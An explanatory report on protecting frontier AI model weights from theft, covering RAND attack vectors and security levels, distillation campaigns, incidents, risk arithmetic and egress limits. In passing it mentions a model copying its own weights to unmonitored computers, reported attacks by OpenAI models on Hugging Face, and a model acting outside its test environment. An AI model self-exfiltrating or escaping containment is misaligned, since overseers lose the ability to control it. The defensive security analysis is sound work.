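# Preventing the theft of AI model weights, and agreeing that the protection is good enough

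## What model weight theft is and how protection is graded

Model weight theft is the unauthorised copying of an artificial intelligence (AI) model's weights, the numbers that make up the model. Developers produce the weights through training, in which software processes vast amounts of text and other data and adjusts the numbers in small steps until the model performs well. A finished model is little more than its weights and a short description of how they fit together, called the architecture. Anyone with both, and enough computers, can run the model. Security specialists use the word exfiltration for moving data out of a protected system without permission.

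Companies first guarded weights as trade secrets. As models grew more capable, governments came to see them as a national security matter too. Theft also complicates any agreement to build AI carefully, because a consortium (a group of developers, states or both that sets joint rules) cannot make a thief follow its rules. Much of the vocabulary for the problem comes from *Securing AI Model Weights*, a report by the American nonprofit research organisation RAND (2024). The report draws on a literature review and interviews with 32 experts, including government security officials and security staff at the leading AI companies.

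### What the weights are and where copies sit

Weight files are large. Makers of closed models seldom publish their sizes, but the chip maker Nvidia (2026) lists 1.65 trillion parameters, another word for weights, for the open Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro. Those weights take up 3.3 terabytes at two bytes each, a common precision, or about 0.8 terabytes at four bits each.

Large weight files are harder to steal because terabytes take time to move and the traffic stands out. But *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) shows that compression designed for exfiltration can significantly shorten the theft. A thief also may not need the whole file. Many large models use only some of their parts for any given word (DeepSeek's activates 49 billion of its 1.65 trillion parameters), and RAND warns that even a quarter of such a model might provide dangerous capabilities. RAND advises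 planning as if the weights were at least ten times smaller than they are in memory, which would be 330 gigabytes or less for the 3.3-terabyte file.

A developer usually keeps more than one copy of a model, and RAND considers five settings in which it has to protect them: the training cluster, the research environment where staff adjust and study the trained model, the servers that run it for the company's own employees, the servers that answer the public, and the machines of outside organisations that run it on their own premises. The weights become more exposed once training ends. *CloakLM* (Jain, Go and Mahajan, 2026) explains that during training the weights change constantly and stay on a few tightly managed clusters. To serve customers, the developer copies a finished version onto many machines, often rented from cloud companies, and leaves it there for long periods. On rented machines,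 the developer controls the software, while the cloud company owns and operates the hardware.

A thief needs only one copy of the weights, and it can be one that nobody is watching, such as a backup, a snapshot left over from training, or a duplicate that a researcher meant to delete. Terabytes of data can also leak by accident. According to RAND, Microsoft exposed 38 terabytes of confidential data in 2023 through an access token that granted more access than intended. That is more than eleven times the size of the DeepSeek file at two bytes per parameter.

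Encryption protects weights on disk and in transit, but it does not fully protect them while the model is running. The chip must read the weights from its memory to produce each fragment of text. According to Jain and colleagues, encrypting that memory would slow every read prohibitively, so the weights stay there unencrypted for as long as the service runs. Confidential computing is a partial remedy. It uses hardware meant to keep data encrypted in memory and inaccessible to the machine's own operators during use. On current Nvidia chips, however, it encrypts traffic to and from the graphics processor and restricts access to the processor's main memory, but does not encrypt the data in that memory.

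### What a thief gains

Training a model is expensive, but running it afterward is cheap. RAND cites training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, against less than half a cent to generate a thousand tokens, or roughly 750 words. These are 2024 figures for models that have long been surpassed, but they illustrate the gap. Someone who steals the weights avoids the training cost and pays only to run the model. The thief also needs computers and the model's architecture, but might be able to infer the architecture from the weights.

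A model's safeguards mostly do not survive theft. Filters on questions and answers, staff who watch for abuse, and the power to close an account all stay with the developer. The developer builds other safeguards into the weights by training the model to refuse certain requests, but further training can undo that. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) warns that a thief could strip the safeguards and redistribute an unconstrained version at scale. Retraining also lets a thief adapt the model to new purposes. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) points out that a thief faces none of the reputational, legal or commercial pressures that push a legitimate developer towards caution.

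The owner also cannot get the stolen copy back. A company can cancel a stolen password within minutes, but it cannot cancel a file on someone else's computers. RAND counts one case, arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly, and cites press reports of leaks of models from Meta and the French company Mistral. As of December 2025, there was no confirmed, publicly documented weight theft, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. This is less reassuring than it sounds, because many of the national security experts who spoke to RAND said that the vast majority of the top-level state attacks they knew of had never become public.

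The techniques and know-how that go into building models are also worth stealing. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up to the RAND study, compares them with weights. A thief who steals weights has a working model immediately, without further research. Know-how doesn't provide a model, but it can improve every model the thief trains afterwards, if the thief has the computers, data and engineers to use it. It is also harder to guard, because a conversation can be enough to pass it on, whereas weights have to leave as a large file.

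### Distillation, account misuse and open release

Distillation copies a model's abilities without copying its weights. The attacker asks the model many questions and trains another model on the answers. RAND includes distillation in its list of attacks because the attacker may end up with a functional equivalent of the original. It also lists model extraction, which means working out the actual weights from the model's answers. Researchers have recovered one component of several OpenAI models this way, using ordinary customer access. It is unclear whether anyone could recover a whole model, and the experts' opinions ranged from "very easy" to "obviously infeasible". Distillation needs its own risk estimate, because a cap on data leaving the building does little against an attack that uses normal answers to customers.

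An attacker who misuses a stolen account gets only the model's answers. The model still runs on the developer's machines, behind the developer's filters, and the developer can close the account. RAND excludes misuse of legitimate access from its scope. Account misuse is harder to separate from weight theft when the account belongs to an employee, because an attacker could use it to lift the limits on a customer's queries in preparation for a distillation attack, or to get closer to accessing the weights.

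In an open release, the developer deliberately publishes the weights. DeepSeek, for example, distributes the weights of its V4 models under the MIT licence, a permissive open-source licence. Once a model is public, guarding particular copies is pointless. As with theft, anyone can retrain the model and nobody can recall it. But a developer planning a release can test the model first, build in what protection it can, or decide not to publish, whereas theft removes that choice. Closed models are also more capable on average than open ones, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

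### The 38 ways in

RAND lists 38 attack vectors in nine categories. It included a vector if there was evidence that someone had used it successfully against a real system, if several experts reported such cases that were not public, or if most of the experts who commented thought it was new but likely.

| Category | Number | Attack vectors |
|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code | 4 | Flaws with an available fix that the victim has not installed; known flaws without a complete fix; individual zero-days (flaws unknown to those who could fix them); access to zero-days in bulk |
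| Compromising existing credentials | 4 | Tricking staff; guessing or cracking passwords; finding exposed passwords and keys; widening access already gained |
| Undermining the access control system | 4 | Weak encryption or authentication; deliberate backdoors; faults in the access control code; theft of secrets on which a protocol depends |
| Bypassing the main security system | 3 | Configuration mistakes; less secure extra copies; less secure alternative ways to log in |
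| AI-specific attacks | 5 | Flaws in machine-learning software and hardware; sabotage of the machine-learning supply chain; prompts that make a system run code; model extraction; distillation |
| Nontrivial access to data or networks | 3 | Reaching networks with no outside connection; side-channel attacks, which infer secrets from signals such as power use or radio emissions; eavesdropping and wiretaps |
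| Unauthorised physical access | 7 | Direct access to sensitive systems; planting portable devices; access to devices kept elsewhere; evading entry controls; breaking through hardware security; armed break-in; military takeover |
| Supply chain attacks | 3 | Services and equipment the developer uses; outside code and infrastructure built into its software; vendors with access to information |
| Human intelligence | 5 | Bribes and cooperation; extortion; placing a candidate in a job; leverage over the organisation; access that the organisation itself approves |

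Many of these are independent routes to the weights, so strength in one place does not make up for weakness in another. For example, excellent software security does not stop a bribed engineer. Attackers also combine vectors. Many experts think a side-channel attack is too slow to extract terabytes of weights, for instance, but it might capture the short key that decrypts them.

The experts then rated, from 1 to 5, how feasible each vector is for attackers of different strength. Each score represents the chance that a single operation succeeds against an average technology company with basic security. If each operation independently succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one of n operations succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^n. At 2 percent per operation, fifty operations give about 64 percent. Success here means only that the attacker gets closer to the weights, so the scores don't directly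 give the chance of a complete theft.

Eight attack vectors are feasible for capable states but probably out of reach for anyone weaker. A company that plans only for criminals could leave all eight uncovered. Opinions differed most about these states, the strongest attackers, but nearly everyone worried about insiders, people with legitimate access who help a theft willingly or under pressure.

### Five classes of attacker, five levels of protection

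RAND groups attackers into five classes by operational capacity, OC1 to OC5, and matches each class with a security level, SL1 to SL5. These definitions are still in use. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reprinted them in July 2026, but labeled the weight security levels WSL to distinguish them from a new scale for know-how.

| Attacker class | Staff and time | Budget for the operation | What the attacker starts with | Matching security level |
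|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1: amateurs | One person with limited professional expertise, several days | Up to $1,000 | No infrastructure and no access | SL1: can likely thwart amateur attempts |
| OC2: professional opportunists | One broadly capable person, several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Personal attack infrastructure, no access | SL2: can likely thwart most professional opportunistic efforts |
| OC3: crime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months; or an insider with far fewer resources | Up to $1 million | Major attack infrastructure but no access; for an insider, significant access | SL3: can likely thwart cybercrime syndicates or insiders |
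| OC4: standard operations by leading cyber institutions | 100 experienced people from several professions, one year | Up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure and state resources, such as legal cover and intercepted communications | SL4: can likely thwart most such operations |
| OC5: top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge, several years | Up to $1 billion | State infrastructure and access built up over decades | SL5: could plausibly claim to thwart most such operations |

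The classes describe operations rather than countries. The same intelligence service might run an OC4 operation against one company and save OC5 operations for a handful of targets. The top cyber nations can each mount more than 100 OC4 operations a year. The budget grows tenfold from OC3 to OC4 and a hundredfold from OC4 to OC5. SL1 to SL4 are described as "likely" able to stop their attackers, while one could only "plausibly" claim this for SL5.

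Each level includes the requirements of the levels below it. SL1 is ordinary good practice, such as a second proof of identity at login and regular software updates. SL2 confines the weights to servers, encrypts them in storage and brings in outside testers, but it does not cover insiders, although they are among the biggest risks at that level. SL3 adds protection against insiders. Even authorised staff cannot read the weights directly, sensitive code changes need two people's approval, and no more than 20 people can make copies. SL4 moves the weights to physically separate machines and limits outgoing data in the hardware itself. SL5, which RAND considered out of reach in 2024, requires a completely isolated network and protection equivalent to that of Top Secret material. SL3 requires two independent security layers, SL4 four and SL5 eight. A layer counts as independent only if it should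 hold after all the others have failed.

A level is based on expert judgement about which measures should stop which attackers, not on measurement. The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed more about the higher levels. RAND says that its lists are neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime, and that the levels do not determine what outcome is required. So a consortium cannot tell whether protection is good enough from a rating such as "at or just below level three", which EconoTimes' *Anthropic and OpenAI Systems Highly Vulnerable to Nation-State Hackers, FT Reports* relayed for Anthropic and OpenAI in December 2026.

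### When protection is adequate

The theft hazard is the estimated chance per year that a named class of attacker steals the weights. The consortium needs a limit on this hazard, agreed beforehand. Protection against that class of attacker is adequate when it keeps the hazard below the limit for a stated period.

A claim that protection is good enough should name the attacker, because the same data centre may be adequate against a crime syndicate and hopeless against a top-priority state operation. It should also cover a fixed period, because attackers improve. The feasibility scores describe the situation at the time of the study, and some could change substantially. The parties should settle the limit in advance, because somebody, such as a developer with an expensive cluster standing idle, will have a reason to move it afterwards.

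Suppose, to use invented numbers, a consortium tolerates a hazard of 2 percent a year from OC4 attackers for 18 months. A steady hazard at that limit gives a chance of theft of 1 − 0.98^1.5, or about 3 percent, over the period. If the analysts' estimates run from 1 to 5 percent a year, the protection may well be adequate, but nobody has shown that it is. The members can strengthen the defences or look for better evidence, and they should have agreed at the outset whose estimate counts.

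A consortium therefore has to decide which class of attacker to protect against, which copies of the weights count, and how much hazard it will accept. These choices are as much political as technical, because higher levels of protection cost money and slow down research. The consortium must then judge whether the protection works, using evidence that members who distrust one another can accept.

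The remaining decision is when developers may resume scaling, which means training more capable models with more computing power. A judgment that protection is good enough for one model does not automatically apply to a more capable one, which is a more valuable target and may attract attackers who would not have tried to steal its predecessor. RAND expects some SL5 measures to take years to put in place, so work on them has to begin well before anyone trains a model that needs them.

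## Estimating who would steal the weights and how likely it is

Each estimate of the likelihood of theft covers one model, one holder and one class of attacker, so analysts start by naming all three. They then ask what the attacker would gain, what it would need to use the weights, how soon openly available models will catch up, and whether something easier than theft would serve the attacker as well. They assign percentages only after answering these questions.

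### Which model

The model most worth stealing may be one the public has never used. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed an internal system called Model 2, which it has no plans to release. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Model 2 is somewhat more capable than Mythos 5, which Anthropic offers by invitation only. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger Zvi (2026) wrote that the theft of Model 2 would be "extremely bad".

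Banerjee argues in *Why Steal Model Weights?* that an unreleased model would be valuable to a thief if it sped up AI research. If a company's model made its research five times faster, a country that is behind could steal it, run it in its own laboratories and get the same speed-up. Banerjee thinks a model that gives no such boost may not be worth the trouble of stealing.

Models already on sale belong on the list too, and products with different names can have the same weights. Fable 5, which anyone can buy, has the same weights as Mythos 5, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's reading of the company's document. The public version only adds more filters that block requests. Those filters run on the developer's servers, so a thief who copied Fable 5's weights would have Mythos 5 without the filters.

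### Who wants it, and why

In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic said it aimed to protect its model weights from cybercriminals, hacktivists and corporate spies. It excluded state programmes that specifically target the company, about ten non-state groups with state-level resources, and "sophisticated insiders", meaning people who have lasting access to systems that process the weights or can request temporary access.

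States have the strongest motives to steal weights. In a position statement on open-weight models, Anthropic quotes US Vice President Vance's warning that authoritarian regimes have stolen AI and used it to strengthen their armed forces, intelligence services and surveillance. A state can do this without selling or publishing the model, and it has good reasons to keep the theft secret. Banerjee points out that exposure would harm its diplomatic relations. The victim would also tighten its security, so the state might get only one chance.

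Criminals would gain a model that never refuses to help with fraud and hacking. Making money from the weights themselves is harder. A thief who sold public access would compete with the original developer, which has more chips and lower costs per answer. Banerjee suggests that another state might pay more than $100 million for the weights, but only countries racing to build advanced AI would be interested.

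Hacktivists might publish the weights out of conviction. They would not need computers to run the model themselves, and the damage would spread furthest because anyone else could then run it. Banerjee considers this very unlikely unless AI makes weak attackers much stronger.

A rival company that stole the weights would get a working product and some insight into how its competitor built it, though opinions differ on how much. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that weights can reveal some of the innovations behind them. Banerjee expects a thief to learn little beyond the architecture, unless the developer trained the model on internal documents, in which case the thief could ask the model about them. The rival could also train its own models on the stolen model's outputs, with no account limits and with the model's reasoning fully visible.

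Banerjee's list also includes the model itself, which might copy its weights to computers that nobody monitors. *AISN #78* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reported that OpenAI models attacked the model-sharing platform Hugging Face in July 2026, which makes this threat harder to dismiss.

### What a thief needs to use the weights

The computing power a thief needs depends on what the weights are for. The four-bit version of DeepSeek V4 Pro, at about 0.8 terabytes, would fit in the memory of one server with eight Nvidia H200 chips, which hold 141 gigabytes each. A criminal group could rent such a server. A state that wanted to speed up its AI research would have to run many copies at once, which would require a large data centre.

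The thief also needs serving software, which splits the model across chips and handles requests. Free programs do this for open models, but a closed model may have features that no public program supports, so engineers would have to write the missing parts. One reader of Banerjee's post pointed out that a bare list of numbers is harder to use than a saved file that also records the model's structure. A company that already trains and serves large models has people who can do this work, while a gang would have to find such people.

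All this takes time, and the thief's advantage lasts only until openly available models catch up. If they will match the stolen model in ten months and the thief needs three months to get it running, the thief has an advantage for seven months. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found that between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the computing power needed for a given level of language-model performance about every eight months. At that rate, a rival that now has an eighth of the computing power it needs would have enough in two years without buying more chips.

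Sources disagree about how far ahead the leading closed models are. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* considers GLM 5.3, from the Chinese company Zhipu, as capable as Mythos 5. If so, a thief would gain very little by stealing Mythos 5. But according to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), Zhipu tried to copy Fable's hacking abilities shortly before it released GLM 5.3, which suggests that the leading closed models still have abilities worth stealing.

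### Distillation and research ideas as substitutes

An attacker who can get most of the benefit of a model by distilling it has less reason to steal its weights. On 8 September 2026, the US National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI (Zhipu's name abroad) of distilling American models on an industrial scale since late 2024. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of 'systematic' distillation of U.S. AI models* reports that the agencies described distillation as the core of these companies' development strategy. Moonshot alone allegedly drew on 18 American models.

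The agencies were more careful about the Chinese state's role. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* quotes them as saying the campaigns ran "likely with Chinese government awareness". A Chinese embassy spokesman called the allegations a deliberate attack on China's AI development, and none of the six companies responded to requests for comment.

Anthropic's own published counts show how large these campaigns are. Anthropic can see the traffic directly, but it attributed the campaigns to particular companies itself, and it is an interested party.

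| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million | Made Claude write out its reasoning, then trained Qwen models on it |
| Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million | Passed its own customers' requests to Claude and kept at least some of the answers |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | Relayed customers' requests and extracted hidden reasoning |
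| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | Extracted Claude's reasoning and used Claude to clean it up |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | Replayed its customers' conversations through Claude |

Together these come to about 190 million exchanges. Anthropic had put the total for Chinese laboratories at 16 million in February, according to Lawfare. Anthropic considers roughly 10,000 transcripts enough for a successful distillation attack if they measurably improve the copying model at coding, hacking or biology.

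Distillation is cheap compared with training a model from scratch, but it costs more than it appears to. The US agencies noted that DeepSeek's well-known figure of $5.6 million for training excludes what the company spent on acquiring distilled data. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote in April 2026 that distillers cannot reproduce the full capabilities of the original model, according to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026). Distillation also works only on models that the attacker can query. Anthropic says it has seen no distillation attempts against Mythos 5 or its predecessor, Mythos Preview, neither of which is open to the public.

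Stealing research ideas is the other substitute for stealing weights. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues count 44 ways to steal them, and the experts they consulted rated recruiting staff and other methods that rely on people as highly feasible even for amateurs. The thief still has to train a model, but for a country with plenty of chips and engineers, a method that cuts training costs to a third may be worth more than one finished model that will be out of date in a year.

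### Does closing the cheaper routes make theft more likely?

In its August 2026 report, Anthropic argues that stricter customer checks and defences against distillation make stealing the weights comparatively more attractive, because they make it more expensive to get at a model's abilities without safeguards.

A simple inequality shows when this holds. Let V be the value of the weights to the attacker, S the value of what the attacker can get by cheaper means, p the chance that a theft succeeds, and C its cost, including the cost of exposure. Theft is worth attempting when

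p × (V − S) > C.

With invented figures, in millions of dollars, of V = 500, S = 400 and C = 60, and with p = 0.3, the left side is 30, so the attacker sticks to distillation. If better defences against distillation cut S to 200, the left side rises to 90 and theft becomes worthwhile. But if the weights are also well guarded and p is only 0.1, the left side is 30 again and theft is not worthwhile. The argument therefore applies to attackers with a realistic chance of success, chiefly states and well-placed insiders.

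The evidence so far shows attackers moving to easier models or to other accounts. When Fable's safeguards frustrated Zhipu, its staff switched to the older Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's leading model, because they judged that these models had weaker safeguards. When Anthropic banned one pool of accounts Alibaba was using, the traffic quickly moved to a second pool. In the inequality, S barely fell, because other models and accounts remained. One developer closing these routes alone probably does little to encourage theft. If every member of a consortium closed them at once, S would fall much further, so the consortium should strengthen the protection of the weights first.

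Nobody has documented a distiller that turned to stealing weights. This is weak evidence against the argument, because the attackers most likely to make the switch are also the best at hiding it. An intelligence service, rather than the companies that run fake accounts, might also steal the weights and pass them on.

### The public record

The known incidents cover leaked weights, stolen documents and unauthorised use, but no confirmed theft of a leading company's most advanced weights.

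In March 2023 the weights of LLaMA, which Meta had been giving to approved researchers, appeared on a public forum. In January 2024 a Mistral model appeared online, and the company's chief executive said that an employee of a customer with early access had leaked it. Both copies came from outside the developer's own systems, so better security on those systems would not have prevented the leaks.

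Two cases concern AI know-how rather than model weights. In early 2023 a hacker entered OpenAI's internal messaging system and took details of its technology from staff discussions, but did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and keeps its models, the New York Times reported in July 2024. OpenAI did not disclose the breach at the time. In 2024 US prosecutors charged an engineer who had worked at Google with taking AI trade secrets and passing them to two firms in China (Axios, *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets*, 2026).

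The incident that came closest to a top model became known in April 2026. Contractors at companies that label data for Anthropic exploited a flaw in a data-collection platform and obtained an API key, a code that lets software query a model. The key worked for several models, including Mythos Preview, which they could query for about two weeks. Anthropic learned of this from an outside tip and cut off access within 90 minutes. The contractors took no weights or customer data. Zvi's main worry was that they might have used the access for distillation.

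Most of these cases involve people with some legitimate access. They are a reason to take insiders and suppliers seriously, but they are little evidence of what share of all thefts those groups commit, because a leaker who posts weights on a forum gets noticed, while an intelligence service that runs them in its own data centre may never be.

### What the absence of a known theft can show

Suppose five companies have each held valuable weights for three years, which makes 15 company-years without a known theft. If each company's risk of theft were 20 percent a year and every theft became public, the chance of this record would be 0.8^15, or about 3.5 percent, so the record would be good evidence that the risk is lower. But if only one theft in ten becomes public, the chance is 0.98^15, or about 74 percent, and the record is almost no evidence of a lower risk. Even with perfect detection,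 15 company-years without a theft cannot rule out risks below about 18 percent a year at 95 percent confidence.

The estimate therefore depends mainly on how many thefts would be discovered. Recent experience at Anthropic is discouraging. From May 2025 to April 2026, its biological-weapons filters were off for about 50,000 outside workers, and the setting that disabled them also disabled the record of flagged conversations. The company concluded that there was an "increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us". In a letter to Anthropic, Rep. Casar's office in the US Congress complained that the company had taken roughly three months to notice an April 2026 incident in which a model under test acted outside its test environment. Neither failure involved weights, which Anthropic guards more closely, but they show that a serious lapse can go unnoticed for months even at a company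 that is looking for such lapses.

The absence of known thefts is more informative about thieves whose actions would reveal the theft. Extortionists would have made demands, and hacktivists would have published the weights. If a thief sold access to a stolen model, the developer could identify it. In one method Banerjee describes, the developer trains the model to respond in a distinctive way to a secret phrase, then tries the phrase on the suspect service. The developer can't run this test if a state steals the model and keeps it to itself.

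Mandatory reporting would make a lack of reported thefts stronger evidence that none had happened, at least for thefts that companies detect. In a June 2026 legislative proposal, Anthropic (2026) included unauthorised exfiltration of weights in its definition of a "critical safety incident".

The past is also a poor guide to the models of next year. Most of those company-years concern weaker models that fewer attackers wanted.

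### How AI changes the attackers and the defenders

RAND sorts attackers by their staff, money, time and the access they start with. AI that can find and exploit software flaws lets attackers do more with the same staff, money and time. Anthropic's threat analysts wrote in September 2026 that lone operators now sustain campaigns against many victims, which a year earlier would have required many skilled people. The analysts no longer treat the sophistication of an attack as a reliable sign of who is behind it.

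Two of their cases show what this could mean for weights. In one, suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal group known for data theft and extortion, went from a single stolen developer token to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours. They also took more than a terabyte of data from a technology provider, more than the whole four-bit DeepSeek file. In the other, a group that Anthropic links to Russian espionage had AI agents check whether security products detected its malware and rebuild it until they no longer did. A defence that depends on recognising known tools is much less useful against such an attacker. None of these operations used Anthropic's strongest models.

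AI also makes Anthropic's count of about ten non-state groups able to mount novel attacks using zero-days less reliable. *The AI Security Landscape* (Meserole, 2026), testimony to the US Congress by the head of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes how quickly zero-days are ceasing to be scarce. In 2025, researchers at Berkeley used the leading models of the time to find 15 in open-source software, and a Google system found about 20. As such abilities spread through distilled and openly released models, more groups will be able to mount these attacks. Meserole also argued that the progress followed a long-standing trend. An assessment covering two years should therefore include the improvement expected in that time.

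However, much of what makes a state dangerous does not depend on software. AI does not give a criminal gang legal power over a supplier, decades of intercepted communications or an agent inside the company. It makes some of RAND's 38 attack vectors more likely to succeed and leaves others, such as an armed break-in, about as likely to succeed as before.

Defenders can use the same abilities to find and repair flaws before anyone exploits them, to sift security alerts and to rewrite old software in safer programming languages. Unlike other defenders, AI developers can use their best models before attackers get anything comparable. Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for securing important software, found 10,000 critical flaws in a month, according to The Next Web. ABC News reported in December 2026 that unreleased models at Anthropic and OpenAI had found weaknesses in some of the mathematics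 used to encrypt information online (*AI models from Anthropic, OpenAI find weaknesses*). If the companies learn of such weaknesses first, they have time to replace the affected encryption.

Even after a flaw is found, somebody has to write a fix, and everyone who runs the software has to install it. Meserole expects organisations with weak defences to suffer most. These may include a leading AI company's suppliers, as the case of the data-labelling platform showed, though not the company itself. Anthropic expects attackers to improve faster than defences, while its weights spread to new data centres whose security varies.

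### The hazard for a single holder

If the weights have the same chance h of being stolen each year, the chance that they are stolen within T years is 1 − (1 − h)^T. Suppose, for example, that h is 20 percent. The chance of getting through two years without a theft is then 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, which leaves a 36 percent chance of theft. The two-year chance of theft is just under 10 percent if h is 5 percent, 19 percent if h is 10 percent, and 64 percent if h is 40 percent.

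Analysts can build the annual figure from its parts. For each class of attacker they estimate the chance of a serious attempt during the year and the chance that it succeeds. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that criminals are certain to try and succeed 1 percent of the time, that an insider tries with a chance of 5 percent and succeeds 30 percent of the time, and that a state tries with a chance of 40 percent and succeeds 45 percent of the time. If these risks are independent, the chance of surviving the year is 0.99 × 0.985 × 0.82, or about 0.80, so the hazard is 20 percent. Changing one assumption at a time gives these results:

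| Change | Hazard per year | Loss within two years |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 36% |
| Distillation becomes harder, and the chance of a state attempt rises from 40% to 60% | 29% | 49% |
| AI raises the criminals' chance of success from 1% to 10% | 27% | 47% |
| Better defences halve the state's chance of success | 11% | 21% |
| Better defences halve the criminals' chance of success | 20% | 35% |

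In this example, money spent on stopping criminals hardly changes the result, because the state accounts for most of the hazard. The money would be well spent if AI were about to make the criminals ten times more successful.

The annual chance of theft is unlikely to stay constant. If it is 20 percent in the first year and 35 percent in the second, because the model has become better known and the attackers better equipped, the chance that the weights are stolen within two years is 1 − 0.8 × 0.65, or 48 percent.

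When analysts disagree, they should report each estimate as well as what evidence would settle the disagreement. Suppose half of them believe the chance of theft is 5 percent a year and half believe it is 35 percent. Using the average of 20 percent a year slightly overstates the two-year risk, giving 36 percent instead of about 34. More importantly, none of the analysts believes the average. The holder has a 10 percent chance of losing the weights in two years under the lower estimate and a 58 percent chance under the higher one, and a decision that is sensible in one case may be reckless in the other.

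The timing of a theft matters too, because the thief gains only what remains of the model's lead over openly available models. If the hazard of theft is h per year and the lead is L years, the expected loss is roughly h × L² / 2 years of lead, as long as h × L is small. At a hazard of 20 percent a year, a one-year lead gives an expected loss of about 1.2 months, and a six-month lead about 0.3 months. Halving the lead cuts the expected loss to a quarter, because a thief has half as long to strike and gains half as much on average from succeeding.

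## Limiting how fast weights can leave a data centre

A thief who has broken into the servers that hold a model still has to get the weights out. *Using an LLM perplexity filter to detect weight exfiltration* points out that the weights can leave only on a physical device or through the data centre's internet connection. On the network, their size helps the defender, because a model's legitimate output is mostly text, which takes up little space. A page of 500 English words takes up about 3 kilobytes, so the 3.3-terabyte version of DeepSeek V4 Pro is as large as 1.1 billion pages.

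An egress limit caps how much data may leave a data centre or server in a given time. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (Rinberg, Carrell et al., 2026) points out that if only 10 gigabytes leave a data centre, nobody can have stolen more than that over the network. Most other defences depend on keeping the attacker out or recognising the attack, but an egress limit works even against someone who fully controls the servers behind it, as long as they cannot change the limit.

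Redwood Research's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits*, an early and detailed case for the idea, compares a model's total lifetime output with the size of its weights. A common rule is to train a model on about 20 tokens of text per parameter. Suppose the model generates as many tokens for its users as it was trained on. An uncompressed token takes about 16 bits, the same as a parameter at common precision, so the output would be 20 times the size of the weights. Redwood Research considers it plausible that heavy compression could reduce a token to 0.1 bits, which would make the output an eighth of the size of the weights. The developer could then serve every customer without sending out enough data to hold the uncompressed model.

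That is an optimistic case. The same post allows for ten or even a hundred times as much use, and cheap mass-market models produce far more output relative to their size. The author, who is not a security specialist, gave a 25 percent chance that upload limits could cheaply stop every theft that doesn't involve breaching the building's physical security, and a 60 percent chance that they would at least be a useful line of defence.

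### Where the limit sits

The limit belongs at a point that every outgoing byte has to pass. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes monitoring equipment on every link between a data centre's computers and the outside world. The equipment is meant for checking compliance with international agreements on AI, but stolen weights would have to cross the same links. Redwood Research proposes bringing all cables through a single entrance, splitting the optical signal so that several independent devices can count the outgoing data, and using cables that physically cannot carry more than a certain rate. An intruder may be able to rewrite a limit set in software, but could not make these cables carry data any faster.

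The limit also has to cover the data centre's total traffic. An attacker who controls 10,000 servers needs each to leak only a ten-thousandth of the weights, which is 330 megabytes for the DeepSeek file. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) gives this as an example of a leak that could finish before anyone has time to step in.

The less a model needs to send, the lower the limit can be. In Redwood Research's design, an inner data centre holds the weights and an outer one exchanges data with customers. Both have a copy of a weaker model whose theft the developer could accept. The inner centre uses the weaker model's predictions to compress each answer, and the outer centre uses the same predictions to restore the text. Prompts never have to come back out, and rejected drafts and most intermediate reasoning can stay inside. The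 outer centre can also add the formatting, which Cankaya and colleagues estimate at about 200 bytes for each token of roughly four characters when a service streams its answers.

Rinberg and colleagues (2026) measured how much such compression can shrink text. On real chat conversations, a small general-purpose model reduced the text to 18 percent of its original size, and versions tuned to the topic reduced it to 9 percent. When a large model first rewrote its solutions to mathematics problems as briefly as possible, they shrank to between 3 and 4 percent.

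Rinberg and colleagues also tried an extreme version in which a small model writes the answer and the large one only answers ten yes-or-no questions about it, so the large model sends out just 10 bits per problem. On the harder tests, this fixed 7 to 38 percent of the problems that the small model had got wrong and the large one could solve. These figures overstate the large model's contribution, because it had the correct solutions to refer to, and on most of the tests the small model did about as well when it answered its own questions. Still, the method shows how a developer could follow the researchers' suggestion to apply stricter limits to more capable models.

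### The exfiltration-time formula

The time a thief needs is

T = S / (c × f × B),

where S is the size of the weights, c the factor by which the thief can compress them, f the share of outgoing traffic that the thief can use unnoticed, and B the amount of data that leaves the data centre each day. Take S = 1,000 gigabytes, B = 100 gigabytes a day and f = 1 percent. These inputs are illustrative and describe no particular company. The thief gets out 1 gigabyte a day, so the theft takes 1,000 days without compression, 62.5 days at c = 16 and 10 days at c = 100.

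Delay protects the weights only if the developer notices the theft in the meantime or the model loses its value. If the developer has a chance p of noticing on any given day, the thief finishes unnoticed with probability (1 − p)^T:

| Compression | Time needed | Chance of finishing unnoticed, p = 0.1% a day | Chance of finishing unnoticed, p = 1% a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 days | 37% | Less than 0.01% |
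| 16 times | 62.5 days | 94% | 53% |
| 100 times | 10 days | 99% | 90% |

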